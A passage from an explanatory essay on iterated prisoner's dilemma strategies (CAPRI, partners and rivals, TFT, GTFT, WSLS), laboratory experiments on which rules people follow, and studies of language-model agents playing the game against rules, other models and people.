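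*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) reached a similar conclusion, but found that such rules can be stable if their players recognise one another. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) identified generous zero-determinant rules, which forgive defection. A player using such a rule accepts more than an equal share of the loss when the two players don't fully cooperate. In all but the smallest populations, these generous rules could replace the uncooperative zero-determinant rules and resist being replaced. Under some conditions they also did better than WSLS.

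### Partners, rivals and friendly rivals

Theorists now divide many of the well-known rules into partners and rivals. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020) defines a partner as a rule that earns R with its own kind and ensures that anyone who pushes its score below R also ends up with less than R. A rival never scores less than the other player.

A GTFT player is a partner if its generosity is below the safe limit, which is 1/3 with Axelrod's payoffs. At exactly 1/3 it is not a partner, and neither is WSLS with the same payoffs. In both cases, full cooperation is still a best reply, but an opponent can lower the player's payoff without lowering its own.

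If a game may end after any round, no rule can be both a partner and a rival. A player who cooperates first can fall T − S behind and never catch up, so a rival must never be the first to cooperate. Two rivals therefore defect in every round, and so can't be partners. In an endless game without mistakes, the first round doesn't affect the average, and TFT is both a partner and a rival. With mistakes, TFT is no longer a partner, because two TFT players average only 2.25 points.

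Murase and Baek searched for rules that remain both in an endless game when players sometimes make the wrong move. They call these rules friendly rivals. A player using such a rule has to forgive accidental defections and punish deliberate ones without knowing which is which. No memory-one rule makes this possible. Among deterministic rules that use the last two rounds, 8 out of 65,536 do, including the combination of TFT and its opposite described earlier. With three rounds of memory, about seven trillion rules do, but that is only about one in 2.6 million.

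Murase and Baek concentrate on a three-round rule called CAPRI, after the initials of its five instructions:

- Cooperate after steady mutual cooperation.
- Accept punishment after defecting by mistake.
- Punish a partner's defection once, then cooperate again.
- Recover cooperation if either player cooperates during mutual defection.
- In all other cases, defect.

Suppose that two CAPRI players are cooperating and B defects by mistake in round 2.

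| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | C | D | C |
| B | C | D (mistake) | C | C |

The pair loses 2 points, as two contrite TFT players do, but CAPRI needs only the record of moves. Its instructions also don't depend on the payoffs, whereas a GTFT player has to know them to choose a safe q. A CAPRI player can also announce the rule, because no partner can use it to outscore them.

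Murase and Baek proved that friendly rivals are evolutionarily robust in populations of any size N, meaning that no single mutant has more than a 1/N chance of taking over. In their simulations CAPRI was the most common rule under nearly all conditions, although it made up only 1 per cent of mutants. However, it had few serious competitors, because the other rules were all reactive apart from the two-round friendly rival in some runs. CAPRI also loses its guarantee against falling behind in relationships that can end, as most real ones can, because its partner might defect while it cooperates and then leave.

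Partners need no such guarantee, and they suit large populations better than rivals do. In Murase and Baek's simulations with only reactive rules, rivals were more common when the benefit of cooperation was low, the population was small or errors were frequent, and partners were more common otherwise. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2023) later found that dividing a population into groups favoured both partnership and rivalry when players had long memories.

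### Which rules are best replies to themselves

Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, describe partners as nice rules that sustain full cooperation as a Nash equilibrium. A rule can also be a best reply to itself without cooperating fully. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, found all the reactive rules that are best replies to themselves in endless games with additive payoffs. Payoffs are additive if each player receives the sum of an amount set by their own move and an amount set by the other player's. The donation game is additive, but Axelrod's game is not.

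Let p be a reactive player's chance of cooperating after a cooperation and q its chance after a defection. In the donation game, ALLC earns bp − c against this player and ALLD earns bq. Any other partner earns a weighted average of the two, with the weight on the first equal to how often it cooperates. The timing of its moves makes no difference. This is also true of a copy of the rule, so a reactive rule is a best reply to itself only if it never makes a move that would earn less than the alternative. That leaves three possibilities:

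- The rule always cooperates with itself. This requires p = 1 and q ≤ 1 − c/b, which covers TFT and GTFT if both players start by cooperating.
- The rule always defects against itself. This requires q = 0 and p ≤ c/b, which covers ALLD and rules that return cooperation too rarely to encourage it.
- The rule uses both moves against itself. This requires p − q = c/b, which makes it an equalizer, so every partner earns the same.

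Lesigang and colleagues proved the corresponding result for any finite number of moves. They then simulated a population of 100 in a donation game with a third, moderately cooperative move. The most common equilibrium rules always made the moderate move against themselves when the benefit from full cooperation was low, and cooperated fully when it was higher. Equalizers stayed rare because mutants displaced them more easily than they displaced any other type.

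Being a best reply to itself is therefore a weak test of a rule, since rules as different as ALLD and GTFT can pass it. Which of these rules a population follows depends on how often mutation produces each one and how well each resists invasion.

### One payoff table, three rankings

The payoffs for very long games with rare mistakes are enough to show how much the choice of criterion matters. The last row gives the best score any rule can get from each partner.

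| Rule | Against ALLC | Against ALLD | Against TFT | Against GTFT (q = 1/3) | Against WSLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 3 | 1 | 2.25 | 3 | 2.25 |
| GTFT (q = 1/3) | 3 | 0.67 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| WSLS | 4 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 3 | 3 |
| Best reply | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose that a player might meet any of these five partners. The average below gives them equal weight.

| Rule | Average score | Worst-case score | Greatest regret |
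|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 2.30 | 1 | 2 |
| GTFT (q = 1/3) | 2.53 | 0.67 | 2 |
| WSLS | 2.55 | 0.5 | 1 |

WSLS has the highest average score, just ahead of GTFT, with TFT last. TFT has the best worst-case score, followed by GTFT and then WSLS. WSLS has the smallest regret, and GTFT and TFT tie.

WSLS ranks first on two measures only because it exploits ALLC after a mistake. If ALLC is not a possible partner, GTFT has the highest average score, 2.42 points, compared with 2.19 for WSLS and 2.13 for TFT. GTFT also has the smallest maximum regret, 0.33, compared with 0.75 for each of the others. TFT still has the best worst-case score. A player who is sure that nobody cooperates unconditionally therefore has good reason to choose GTFT, unless avoiding the lowest scores matters most.

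Another problem with regret is that it compares a rule with a player who already knows the partner's rule. Without mistakes, ALLC and Grim look the same until somebody defects. A player who never defects first misses 2 points a round against ALLC, but one who defects to find out loses 2 points in every later round if the partner is Grim. In a long game where both partners are possible, any rule that makes no random choices therefore has a maximum regret of at least 2 points a round.

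### Why averaging over all populations does not help

Averaging over all populations still requires choosing how much weight to give each one. In the example, GTFT has a higher average than WSLS if the weight on ALLC is less than the sum of three quarters of the weight on TFT and a sixth of the weight on ALLD. Equal weights do not quite meet this condition, but lowering ALLC's weight from 20 to 18 per cent and sharing the difference among the other four rules is enough to put GTFT first.

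Equal weights aren't neutral either, because they depend on how the rules are listed. If a library contains ten variants of TFT and one of WSLS, weighting its entries equally makes TFT-like partners ten times as likely as WSLS partners. Drawing a memory-one rule's four probabilities uniformly at random would instead give rules close to TFT almost no weight, as would Nowak's model of mutation.

In a match of fixed length, ALLD does best if the partner is equally likely to use any possible deterministic rule. Such a rule assigns a move to every possible history. After any history, exactly half of these rules cooperate and half defect, so the partner's next move is a coin toss that the player cannot influence. Reciprocity never helps under this assumption, because partners who reward cooperation are no more likely than partners who punish it.

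Anyone who recommends a reciprocating rule therefore assumes at least that many of the other players respond to how others treat them. That is a reasonable assumption about people, but it has to be based on evidence about them.

### The same problem in ethics

Psychologists and moral philosophers also have to judge rules without a fixed population. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued in *Moral Satisficing* (2010) that much moral behaviour comes from simple social heuristics, which are good or bad only relative to the environment where people use them, an idea known as ecological rationality. One of his examples is the habit of accepting the default, which leads people to be organ donors in countries where they have to opt out but not in countries where they have to opt in.

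If rules are judged by how well they fit the environment, TFT suits a population of responsive partners who rarely make mistakes, and GTFT suits a noisier one. This approach is useful when someone can observe or change the environment. It helps less when someone must choose a rule before knowing the environment, and it still needs a criterion for a good fit.

Rule-consequentialists face the problem more directly. They hold that an act is wrong if it breaks the set of rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences, so they must assume some share of people would accept those rules. If everyone did, there would be no need for rules about dealing with people who reject morality. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), Brad Hooker therefore assumes that about 90 per cent of people accept them, a figure he admits is somewhat arbitrary.

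Michael Ridge objected in 2006 that the choice of a single rate needs a justification. He proposed judging a set of rules by its average consequences over all acceptance rates, from nobody to everybody. Hooker and Guy Fletcher defended a fixed rate in 2008. Holly Smith suggested a third method in 2010, judging each set of rules at the acceptance rate where its consequences are best. She argued, however, that all three versions fail.

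The table shows how the choice of rule can affect scores when there is noise. It gives the average score of the players who adopt a rule when the rest of the population always defects.

| Rule | 20% accept it | 90% accept it | Average over all rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 0.60 | 2.70 | 1.50 |
| TFT | 1.25 | 2.13 | 1.63 |
| GTFT (q = 1/3) | 1.13 | 2.77 | 1.83 |
| WSLS | 1.00 | 2.75 | 1.75 |

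GTFT comes first at Hooker's rate and by Ridge's average, but the two methods give different answers on whether ALLC is better than TFT. At an acceptance rate of 20 per cent, TFT is best. Ridge's method avoids picking one rate by weighting all rates equally, but that is also a choice, and it counts rates that nobody expects as much as likely ones.

Rule-consequentialists also count the welfare of people who reject the rules, which changes the result again. If the defectors' scores are included, ALLC produces the highest average at every rate of acceptance above zero and below 100%. This is because each act of cooperation adds to the pair's total, and the calculation assumes that nobody else starts defecting when cooperators are exploited. A rule-consequentialist therefore needs to know both the rate of acceptance and how a set of rules would change the number of people who break it.

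The economist Ken Binmore objected to drawing moral lessons from TFT's victories. In his 1998 review of Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, he argued that TFT's success depended on which programs happened to be in the competition. TFT is only one of the countless equilibria allowed by the folk theorem, which had already explained how reciprocity can sustain cooperation. Binmore pointed to simulations by Bruce Linster that began with the rules that machines with up to two internal states can follow. Grim, which never forgives a defection, did best in those simulations, so the same kind of moral reasoning would lead people to conclude that they should never forgive.

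Binmore's objection is strong against Axelrod's more specific advice, such as being forgiving, because the best amount of forgiveness depends on the error rate and the other strategies in the population. It is weaker against the general case for cooperating but retaliating against defection, because Bendor and Swistak's theorem does not depend on a particular list of entrants. But in a long game without mistakes, Grim needs the same share of the population as TFT to resist newcomers that recognize each other by their opening moves, so Bendor and Swistak's criterion gives no reason to prefer TFT, the more forgiving rule.

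## Which rules people follow in experiments

A reciprocating rule does well only if enough other players respond to how it treats them. Economists have measured how many people respond this way by paying volunteers to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma in laboratories. When the payoffs and the expected length of the game favour cooperation, most volunteers cooperate conditionally. Otherwise, many always defect. Few volunteers follow win-stay, lose-shift.

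### How experimenters set w

After each round, a computer decides at random whether the match continues. In their instructions to players, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019, *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*) compared a w of 1/2 to rolling a four-sided die and ending the match on a 1 or a 2. When a match ends, the computer pairs each player with another randomly chosen person. The moves have neutral labels, 1 and 2, and players earn a fraction of a cent per point.

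People seem to understand the stopping rule. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) asked participants how many rounds they expected. Their average guesses were 1.96 when the right answer was 2 and 3.81 when it was 4. They also cooperated more under the stopping rule than in matches fixed at the same average length, as backward induction predicts.

Roth and Murnighan introduced the method in 1978, but each of their participants played only one match per treatment, against a programmed opponent. Raising w from 0.105 to 0.895 increased first-round cooperation only from 19 to 36 per cent. Later experiments gave people time to learn. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2018), Dal Bó and Fréchette combined data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. For payoffs like Roth and Murnighan's, they estimate that the same increase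 in w raises first-round cooperation by about 13 percentage points in a person's first match, 39 in the seventh and 61 in the fifteenth.

### Why being an equilibrium is not enough

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011), 266 New York University undergraduates played between 23 and 77 matches each. The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12. The experiment used three values of R and two of w, and each student faced only one combination of the two.

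The third column below gives the invasion threshold for TFT or Grim when all other partners play ALLD. The last two columns give the percentage of players who cooperated in the first round of a match.

| w | R | Share of reciprocators needed | Cooperation, first match | Cooperation, all matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | No share is enough | 34% | 10% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
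| 3/4 | 32 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 16% | 57% | 85% |

When w = 3/4 and R = 32, a reciprocator can expect 128 points against another reciprocator, and a defector can expect 125. Reciprocating therefore gains 3 points against a reciprocator but loses 13 against a defector, the difference between P and S in the first round. It scores higher on average only if reciprocators outnumber defectors by more than 13 to 3, which means they must make up more than 81 per cent of the population.

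Cooperation is an equilibrium in all five rows after the first, but in two of them people cooperated in at most about a quarter of first rounds. A better predictor of behaviour is the share of reciprocators needed for reciprocating to do better than defecting. Economists call cooperation risk-dominant when this share is below one half, because reciprocating is then the better choice for someone who thinks a partner is equally likely to reciprocate or defect.

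The differences grew as participants gained experience. The next table compares matches that began in the first ten rounds of a session with those that began after 110 rounds.

| Share of reciprocators needed | Cooperation early in the session | Cooperation after 110 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No share is enough | 29% | 6% |
| More than half | 31% | 22% |
| Less than half | 47% | 71% |

The averages do not show the differences between groups. In three of the nine sessions where cooperation was risk-dominant, it was lower in the last match than in the first. With w = 1/2 and R = 48, cooperation stayed around 40 per cent, and simulations based on how the students learned suggest that more practice would not have raised it.

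Chance events affected what people learned. In combined data from several experiments, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that people were 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so. They were also about 6 points more likely to cooperate after a 15-round match than after a 5-round one, although the next match was usually with someone else. A group that starts near the threshold can therefore move towards cooperation or defection depending on its early matches.

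About two thirds of the choices in the combined data came from papers that Dal Bó or Fréchette co-wrote. The main results were the same in the data from other researchers alone.

### Inferring a rule from a player's moves

Romero and Rosokha (2023) explain that researchers either ask people to state their rules or infer the rules from people's moves. Inferring rules is difficult because different rules often produce the same moves. If two people cooperate throughout a match, each might be following ALLC, TFT, Grim or WSLS. Even with an uncooperative partner, the difference may not show for several rounds.

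| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's move | C | D | C | D | C |
| ALLC | C | C | C | C | C |
| TFT | C | C | D | C | D |
| Grim | C | C | D | D | D |
| WSLS | C | C | D | D | C |

Against this partner, Grim and WSLS first make different moves in round 5, after both players have defected. Only one match in sixteen lasts that long when w = 1/2, and about one in three when w = 3/4.

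Dal Bó and Fréchette combine evidence from many matches. They start with a list of candidate rules and assume that each person follows one of them throughout, with occasional mistakes. They then find the share of people following each rule and the rate of mistakes that make the observed moves most likely. Even when only a few of a person's matches reveal a rule, they help to interpret the rest.

The estimated shares depend on which candidate rules are on the list. For w = 3/4 and R = 40, Dal Bó and Fréchette used six candidates and estimated that 33 per cent of the students followed TFT, 30 per cent ALLC and 27 per cent Grim. A later estimate from the same experiment, with eleven candidates, put TFT at 21 per cent, Grim at 4 per cent and ALLC at zero, and assigned more than half of the students to rules outside the five most common. If a popular rule is missing from the list, the method tends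 to assign its followers to the most similar rule that is included.

### Asking people for their rules

In their 2019 study, Dal Bó and Fréchette had people state their rules. Participants first played normally for 20 minutes. They then specified a plan, with an opening move and a response to each of the four possible outcomes of a round, but still made every move themselves. Between matches they could compare their moves with the plan and revise it. Finally, the computer played 15 matches using each person's plan, and the points counted towards their pay. Some participants could also choose from a menu that included rules with longer memories.

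Stating a plan might have changed how people played, but their cooperation rates were within about 4 percentage points of those in the 2011 experiment with the same w and payoffs. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The table gives the shares of the five most common rules in four of the treatments, leaving out people who chose any other rule. Suspicious TFT is the version of TFT that starts by defecting.

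| w | R | ALLC | ALLD | TFT | Grim | Suspicious TFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 48 | 4% | 29% | 22% | 42% | 4% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 2% | 59% | 12% | 13% | 13% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 9% | 14% | 36% | 41% | 0% |
| 9/10 | 32 | 2% | 18% | 50% | 22% | 7% |

People choose different rules in different environments. With R = 32, raising w from 3/4 to 9/10 reduced the share of ALLD from 59 to 18 per cent and increased that of TFT from 12 to 50 per cent. In their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that ALLD, TFT and Grim together accounted for most players in 15 of 17 treatments.

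Estimates based on people's moves were often close to the plans the same people stated, but not always. With w = 3/4 and R = 48, 36 per cent chose TFT and 41 per cent chose Grim, while the estimates from their moves were 13 and 56 per cent. This is probably because people cooperated so often in this treatment that their moves seldom showed how they would respond to a defection. Estimates of the total share of conditional cooperators are therefore more reliable than estimates of how many of them forgive a defection.

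Researchers also disagree about whether people follow fixed rules at all. Breitmoser argued in 2015 that most experienced players choose at random after some outcomes. Dal Bó and Fréchette reply that the great majority of what people did perfectly fits one of five deterministic rules. That is weak evidence against random choice, because many matches lasted just a few rounds, and a short sequence of moves can fit a deterministic rule by chance.

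### Why few people seem to use WSLS

WSLS did well in evolutionary simulations, but few people choose it. Dal Bó and Fréchette asked 246 people to build a plan based only on the last round, and three built WSLS. Another 126 people could also use a menu of strategies, and two of them chose WSLS. The 2011 estimates put the share of people using WSLS at zero in five treatments and 2 per cent in the sixth.

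The payoffs partly explain this. With R = 32, a player who defects against WSLS gains 18 points and then loses only 7 in the round of mutual defection, so WSLS cannot deter defection at any w. With R = 48, the gain is 2 points and the loss is 23, so WSLS is a best reply to itself even if w is only 0.09. Yet just three of the 166 people who faced these payoffs chose it.

In an earlier experiment, published in 1996, Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski classified 70 per cent of their players as WSLS-like and 30 per cent as GTFT-like, in both the simultaneous and the alternating game. This result is very different from those of the later studies, perhaps largely because of the choice of categories. Someone who defects against a cooperator and then defects again behaves like WSLS rather than GTFT, but Grim and ALLD players do the same, so with only two categories they would count as WSLS-like.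 The later studies could distinguish these rules because they included Grim and ALLD as categories and participants stated what they would do after mutual defection.

### What would have earned most

The table gives each rule's expected points per match against a randomly chosen member of each population, calculated from the shares of people who chose each rule and assuming that nobody makes mistakes.

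| w | R | ALLC | ALLD | TFT | Grim | GTFT (q = 1/3) | WSLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 48 | 74 | 68 | 77 | 77 | 76 | 76 |
| 3/4 | 32 | 78 | 108 | 102 | 101 | 94 | 91 |
| 3/4 | 48 | 172 | 128 | 177 | 177 | 175 | 175 |
| 9/10 | 32 | 282 | 273 | 303 | 301 | 296 | 292 |

Tit-for-tat (TFT) scores highest, alone or tied with Grim, in three of the four populations. Always defect (ALLD) scores highest in the fourth, where only a quarter of the players use TFT or Grim, short of the 81 per cent that reciprocators need.

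The 59 per cent who chose ALLD in that treatment therefore chose the best strategy against the population they faced. The 14 per cent who chose it with w = 3/4 and R = 48 could have expected about 38 per cent more points from TFT.

When cooperation is worth attempting, choosing among TFT, Grim, GTFT and WSLS matters much less than choosing any of them over ALLD. GTFT and WSLS do slightly worse than TFT and Grim because they cooperate more with defectors, and their ability to restore cooperation is seldom useful when players make no mistakes. These differences also depend on the share of participants who follow each rule, which comes from fairly small groups.

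### How people play when moves can go wrong

Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber added execution errors to an experiment published in 2012. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Players saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one. After each round, the match continued with probability w = 7/8, and the benefit of cooperation ranged from 1.5 to 4 times its cost. Comparison treatments had an error rate of 1/16 or no errors.

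Errors were therefore common. A match lasted eight rounds on average, so two people who always tried to cooperate could expect to defect by mistake twice between them.

People cooperated more in the treatments where cooperation could be an equilibrium. In those treatments, cooperative rules earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful rules there were lenient, meaning that they did not retaliate after a single defection, as with tit for two tats. Many were also forgiving, meaning that they returned to cooperation after punishing a partner.

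Waiting for a second defection before retaliating can help a player tell mistakes from deliberate defection. Suppose that nine tenths of partners always try to cooperate, the rest always try to defect, and each move has a 1/8 chance of being switched by mistake. If a new partner defects in the first round, the chance that it was a mistake is 56 per cent. If the partner defects again in the second round, the chance that both were mistakes is only 16 per cent. A lenient player therefore avoids punishing many cooperative partners, but gives a real defector one more chance.

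Leniency does not appear to depend entirely on noise. In the treatment without errors, where the benefit of cooperating was four times the cost, an estimated 24 per cent of people followed ALLC, 15 per cent TFT, 12 per cent Grim and 6 per cent ALLD, according to figures that Dal Bó and Fréchette reprint. The remaining 43 per cent followed other rules from a list of twenty. When cooperation is valuable, people may therefore follow more varied rules, and more of them may cooperate unconditionally, than one would expect from the usual three rules.

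## AI agents among people and other AI agents

Large language models are programs that learn to write text from huge amounts of existing text. Companies have begun to use them as agents that negotiate contracts or bid in markets on someone's behalf, and these agents may deal repeatedly with the same people and other agents. Researchers have therefore tested language models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against fixed rules, other models and people. The models often cooperate, but whether this benefits them depends on their partners, as it does for TFT.

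### Language models in an evolving population

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments in which successful players became more common. Six of them began with 24 players: two copies each of ten fixed rules, a model from Google and a model from OpenAI. They used Axelrod's payoffs, and each match had a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending after every round, so w was 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. Before every move, a model received the payoffs, the chance of the match ending, the recent moves and an instruction to maximise its total score. Between phases of a tournament, each type gained or lost copies according to the square of its relative score.

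The older models were Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the newer ones were Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. The table shows each model's number of copies in the fifth and final phase and the share of moves on which it cooperated.

| Tournament | TFT | GTFT (q = 0.1) | WSLS | Gemini | OpenAI | Gemini's cooperation | OpenAI's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% ending | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 63% | 81% |
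| Older models, 25% ending | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 47% | 80% |
| Newer models, 10% ending | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 85% | 88% |
| Newer models, 25% ending | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 77% | 87% |
| Newer models, 75% ending | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 2% | 96% |
| Newer models, 10% ending, random player kept in | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 84% | 87% |

When matches had a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, the chance of another round was 1/4, far below the 2/3 that tit-for-tat needs to deter defection. Against tit-for-tat, always defecting then earns an expected 5.3 points and always cooperating earns 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash defected almost every time and grew from 2 copies to 16. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and had disappeared by the third phase.

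Gemini's success had eliminated the players it profited from, and the only other survivors were eight players using suspicious TFT. They also open with defection, so the remaining players earned only about 1 point a move from each other. Over the whole tournament Gemini averaged 2.21 points a move, barely more than GPT-4o mini's 2.17, probably because GPT-4o mini played only in the early phases, when there were still cooperators.

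When each match had a 25 per cent chance of ending after every round, the population of newer models and fixed rules did not change. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe this as an equilibrium, but rounding may explain much of it. A type with two copies had to score about 12 per cent above the average to gain a copy, and about 13 per cent below it to lose one.

In the two ordinary tournaments with a 10 per cent chance of ending, WSLS did best with the older models but gained nothing with the newer ones, although the ten fixed rules were the same. GTFT doubled when a random player was always present, which fits the earlier results on noise. Each tournament ran only once, so differences of a few copies could be due to chance.

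The seventh tournament had a 10 per cent chance of ending and started with four copies each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, a random player and a program that infers its partner's rule. All three models cooperated on more than 92 per cent of their moves. Gemini finished with six copies, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three.

Claude was the most forgiving. It cooperated 63 per cent of the time after a partner had exploited it, compared with 47 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 9 per cent for Gemini. Claude lost few points by this because nobody in the population always defected. If each model opened with cooperation and then kept to the cooperation rates it showed after each outcome, a player who always defected could expect about 33 points against Claude, 24 against GPT-4o mini and 19 against Gemini. A player who always cooperated could expect only about 29.5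 points against Claude, so Claude's forgiveness would have rewarded defection. In practice, Claude might have become less forgiving towards a partner who kept defecting.

### Models that write whole strategies

A model that is asked for one move at a time is hard to predict. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) instead asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe complete strategies, which ChatGPT-4o then turned into programs. For each model and style of prompt, they collected 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. Most of the cooperative and neutral strategies resembled tit-for-tat.

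They then simulated populations of 12 players. Each player had one of the three attitudes and used a randomly chosen strategy with that attitude in each match. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds and used Axelrod's payoffs. As in the fixed-size model of Nowak and colleagues, players with higher scores were more likely to reproduce. Each simulation continued until all 12 players had the same attitude.

In a May 2026 preprint, Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the procedure with four newer models. The table shows how often aggressive players took over when the models received the default prompt, which described the game directly. With noise, each move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed.

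| Model that wrote the strategies | Even mix | Even mix, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting share of aggressive players | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
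| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |

If attitude made no difference to scores, aggressive players would take over in 33 or 67 per cent of runs, matching their starting share. Every figure is below this baseline, so the rise from 12 to 60 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 means that noise removed most of the disadvantage of being aggressive but did not make aggression an advantage.

The average payoffs explain why the same majority of aggressive players led to such different results. With ChatGPT-4o's strategies, aggressive players earned 1.81 points a round from each other, while cooperative players earned only 1.55 from them. Cooperative players made up for this by earning 3 points from each other. With eight aggressive players and four others, these effects cancel out and players of all three attitudes average 1.94 points, so the share of runs in which aggressive players took over almost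 matched their starting share of the population. A larger aggressive majority would have given them an advantage.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies earned 1 point a round against each other, while its cooperative strategies earned 1.89 against the aggressive ones. In the same starting population, aggressive players average 1.32 and cooperative players 2.19. Cooperative players could therefore spread even from a small minority.

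Judging by the payoffs Willis and colleagues report, noise helped aggressive strategies mostly by damaging cooperation between their rivals, as it does between two TFT players. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies earned 2.99 points a round from each other without noise, but only 2.07 with it. Errors alone explain little of that drop, since two players who always tried to cooperate would have averaged 2.89 at the same error rate. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise helps aggressive players because partners cannot tell deliberate defections from accidents, but aggressive strategies earned almost the same from cooperative ones with noise (1.45) as without it (1.42).

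The prompt mattered as much as the model. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to criticise and rewrite its strategies, aggressive players took over from a majority in 59 per cent of runs without noise, compared with 12 per cent when it did not. Differences between companies are also hard to interpret in the extension, because each company's own model turned its strategies into programs. Zúñiga Bolívar ran each simulation 500 times, but always with the same 75 strategies for a given model and prompt, so more runs cannot show how much the results would change if the model wrote a new set.

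Newer models may not produce more cooperative populations in general. Zúñiga Bolívar cites a later study by Willis and others in which newer models led to worse outcomes in populations of hundreds of agents that changed through cultural evolution. It is unclear whether population size or the way strategies spread explains the difference.

### People paired with ChatGPT

When people play against a language model, their choices determine how many cooperators it meets. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 participants at two British universities play seven matches each, either against GPT-5.2 or one another. The payoffs were T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0, and w was 0.8. Participants knew whether their partner was a person or an AI, and the AI started each match with no memory of earlier ones.

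| Partner | Chat | Rounds in which both cooperated | Participants' own cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 45.3% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before each match | 81.2% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 83.2% | 85% |
| Another person | Before every round | 69.0% | About 77% |

A single conversation before the match was enough to produce nearly all of the increase. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 90% of matches with or without chat, so the difference in that round came almost entirely from the participants.

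Without chat, GPT-5.2 played much like TFT, but about 40 per cent of participants appeared to follow ALLD. A participant who always cooperates with TFT can expect 150 points a match, and so can TFT. If the participant always defects, they can expect 105 points and TFT only 68. The participants who defected therefore probably lowered their own earnings as well as the AI's. With chat, ALLD almost disappeared, and the AI's reciprocity earned it far more points.

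The gap between 83.2 and 69.0 per cent overstates how much more willing people were to cooperate with the AI. Both figures count only rounds in which both players cooperated, and GPT-5.2 rarely defected first. Participants' own cooperation rates differed by only about 8 percentage points, and the difference was no longer statistically significant in the last three matches.

The groups also differed in chat time and location. Participants had 120 seconds to chat with the AI before each round but 40 with another person. The two groups who chatted with the AI played at Lancaster, while the human pairs and the group without chat played at Birmingham. Anwar and Georgalos do not expect the location to matter, since the universities have similar students and the procedures were the same. Because no human pairs played without chat, the experiment cannot show whether chat helps more with an AI than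 with a person.

When players could chat before every round, people's most common estimated strategy was tit-for-tat against another person but unconditional cooperation against GPT-5.2, each with a share of about 40 per cent. Unconditional cooperation could make people easy to exploit if an agent began to defect. The evidence for it is weak, however, because GPT-5.2 rarely defected. Fewer than one round in six followed a defection, so the two strategies predicted the same move in most rounds.

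### What restores cooperation between models

GPT-5.2 opens cooperatively, but it does not cooperate in every setting. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested it with five other models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o and the small model Qwen3-30B. Each model had to maximise its own points. In one-shot games, all the models nearly always defected except GPT-4o, the oldest, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

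They then added four mechanisms that can make cooperation rational even for selfish players:

- Repetition: the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and can see the last three rounds.
- Reputation: players change partners every round but can see a new partner's recent history.
- Mediation: players can let a mediator move for them, according to a plan that everyone can read.
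- Contracts: players agree in advance on payments that depend on their moves.

In their prisoner's dilemma, T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. A mediator can make cooperation safe by cooperating for both players if both delegate to it, and defecting on a player's behalf if only that player delegates. A player whose partner has delegated then gets 2 points by delegating too, but at most 1 by choosing a move independently. A contract works if anyone who defects must pay the other player more than 1 point, because that exceeds the 1 point gained by defecting, whatever the partner does.

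The next table gives average payoffs across the prisoner's dilemma and three other social dilemmas, scaled so that players score 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which models that scored well became more common.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of the six models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
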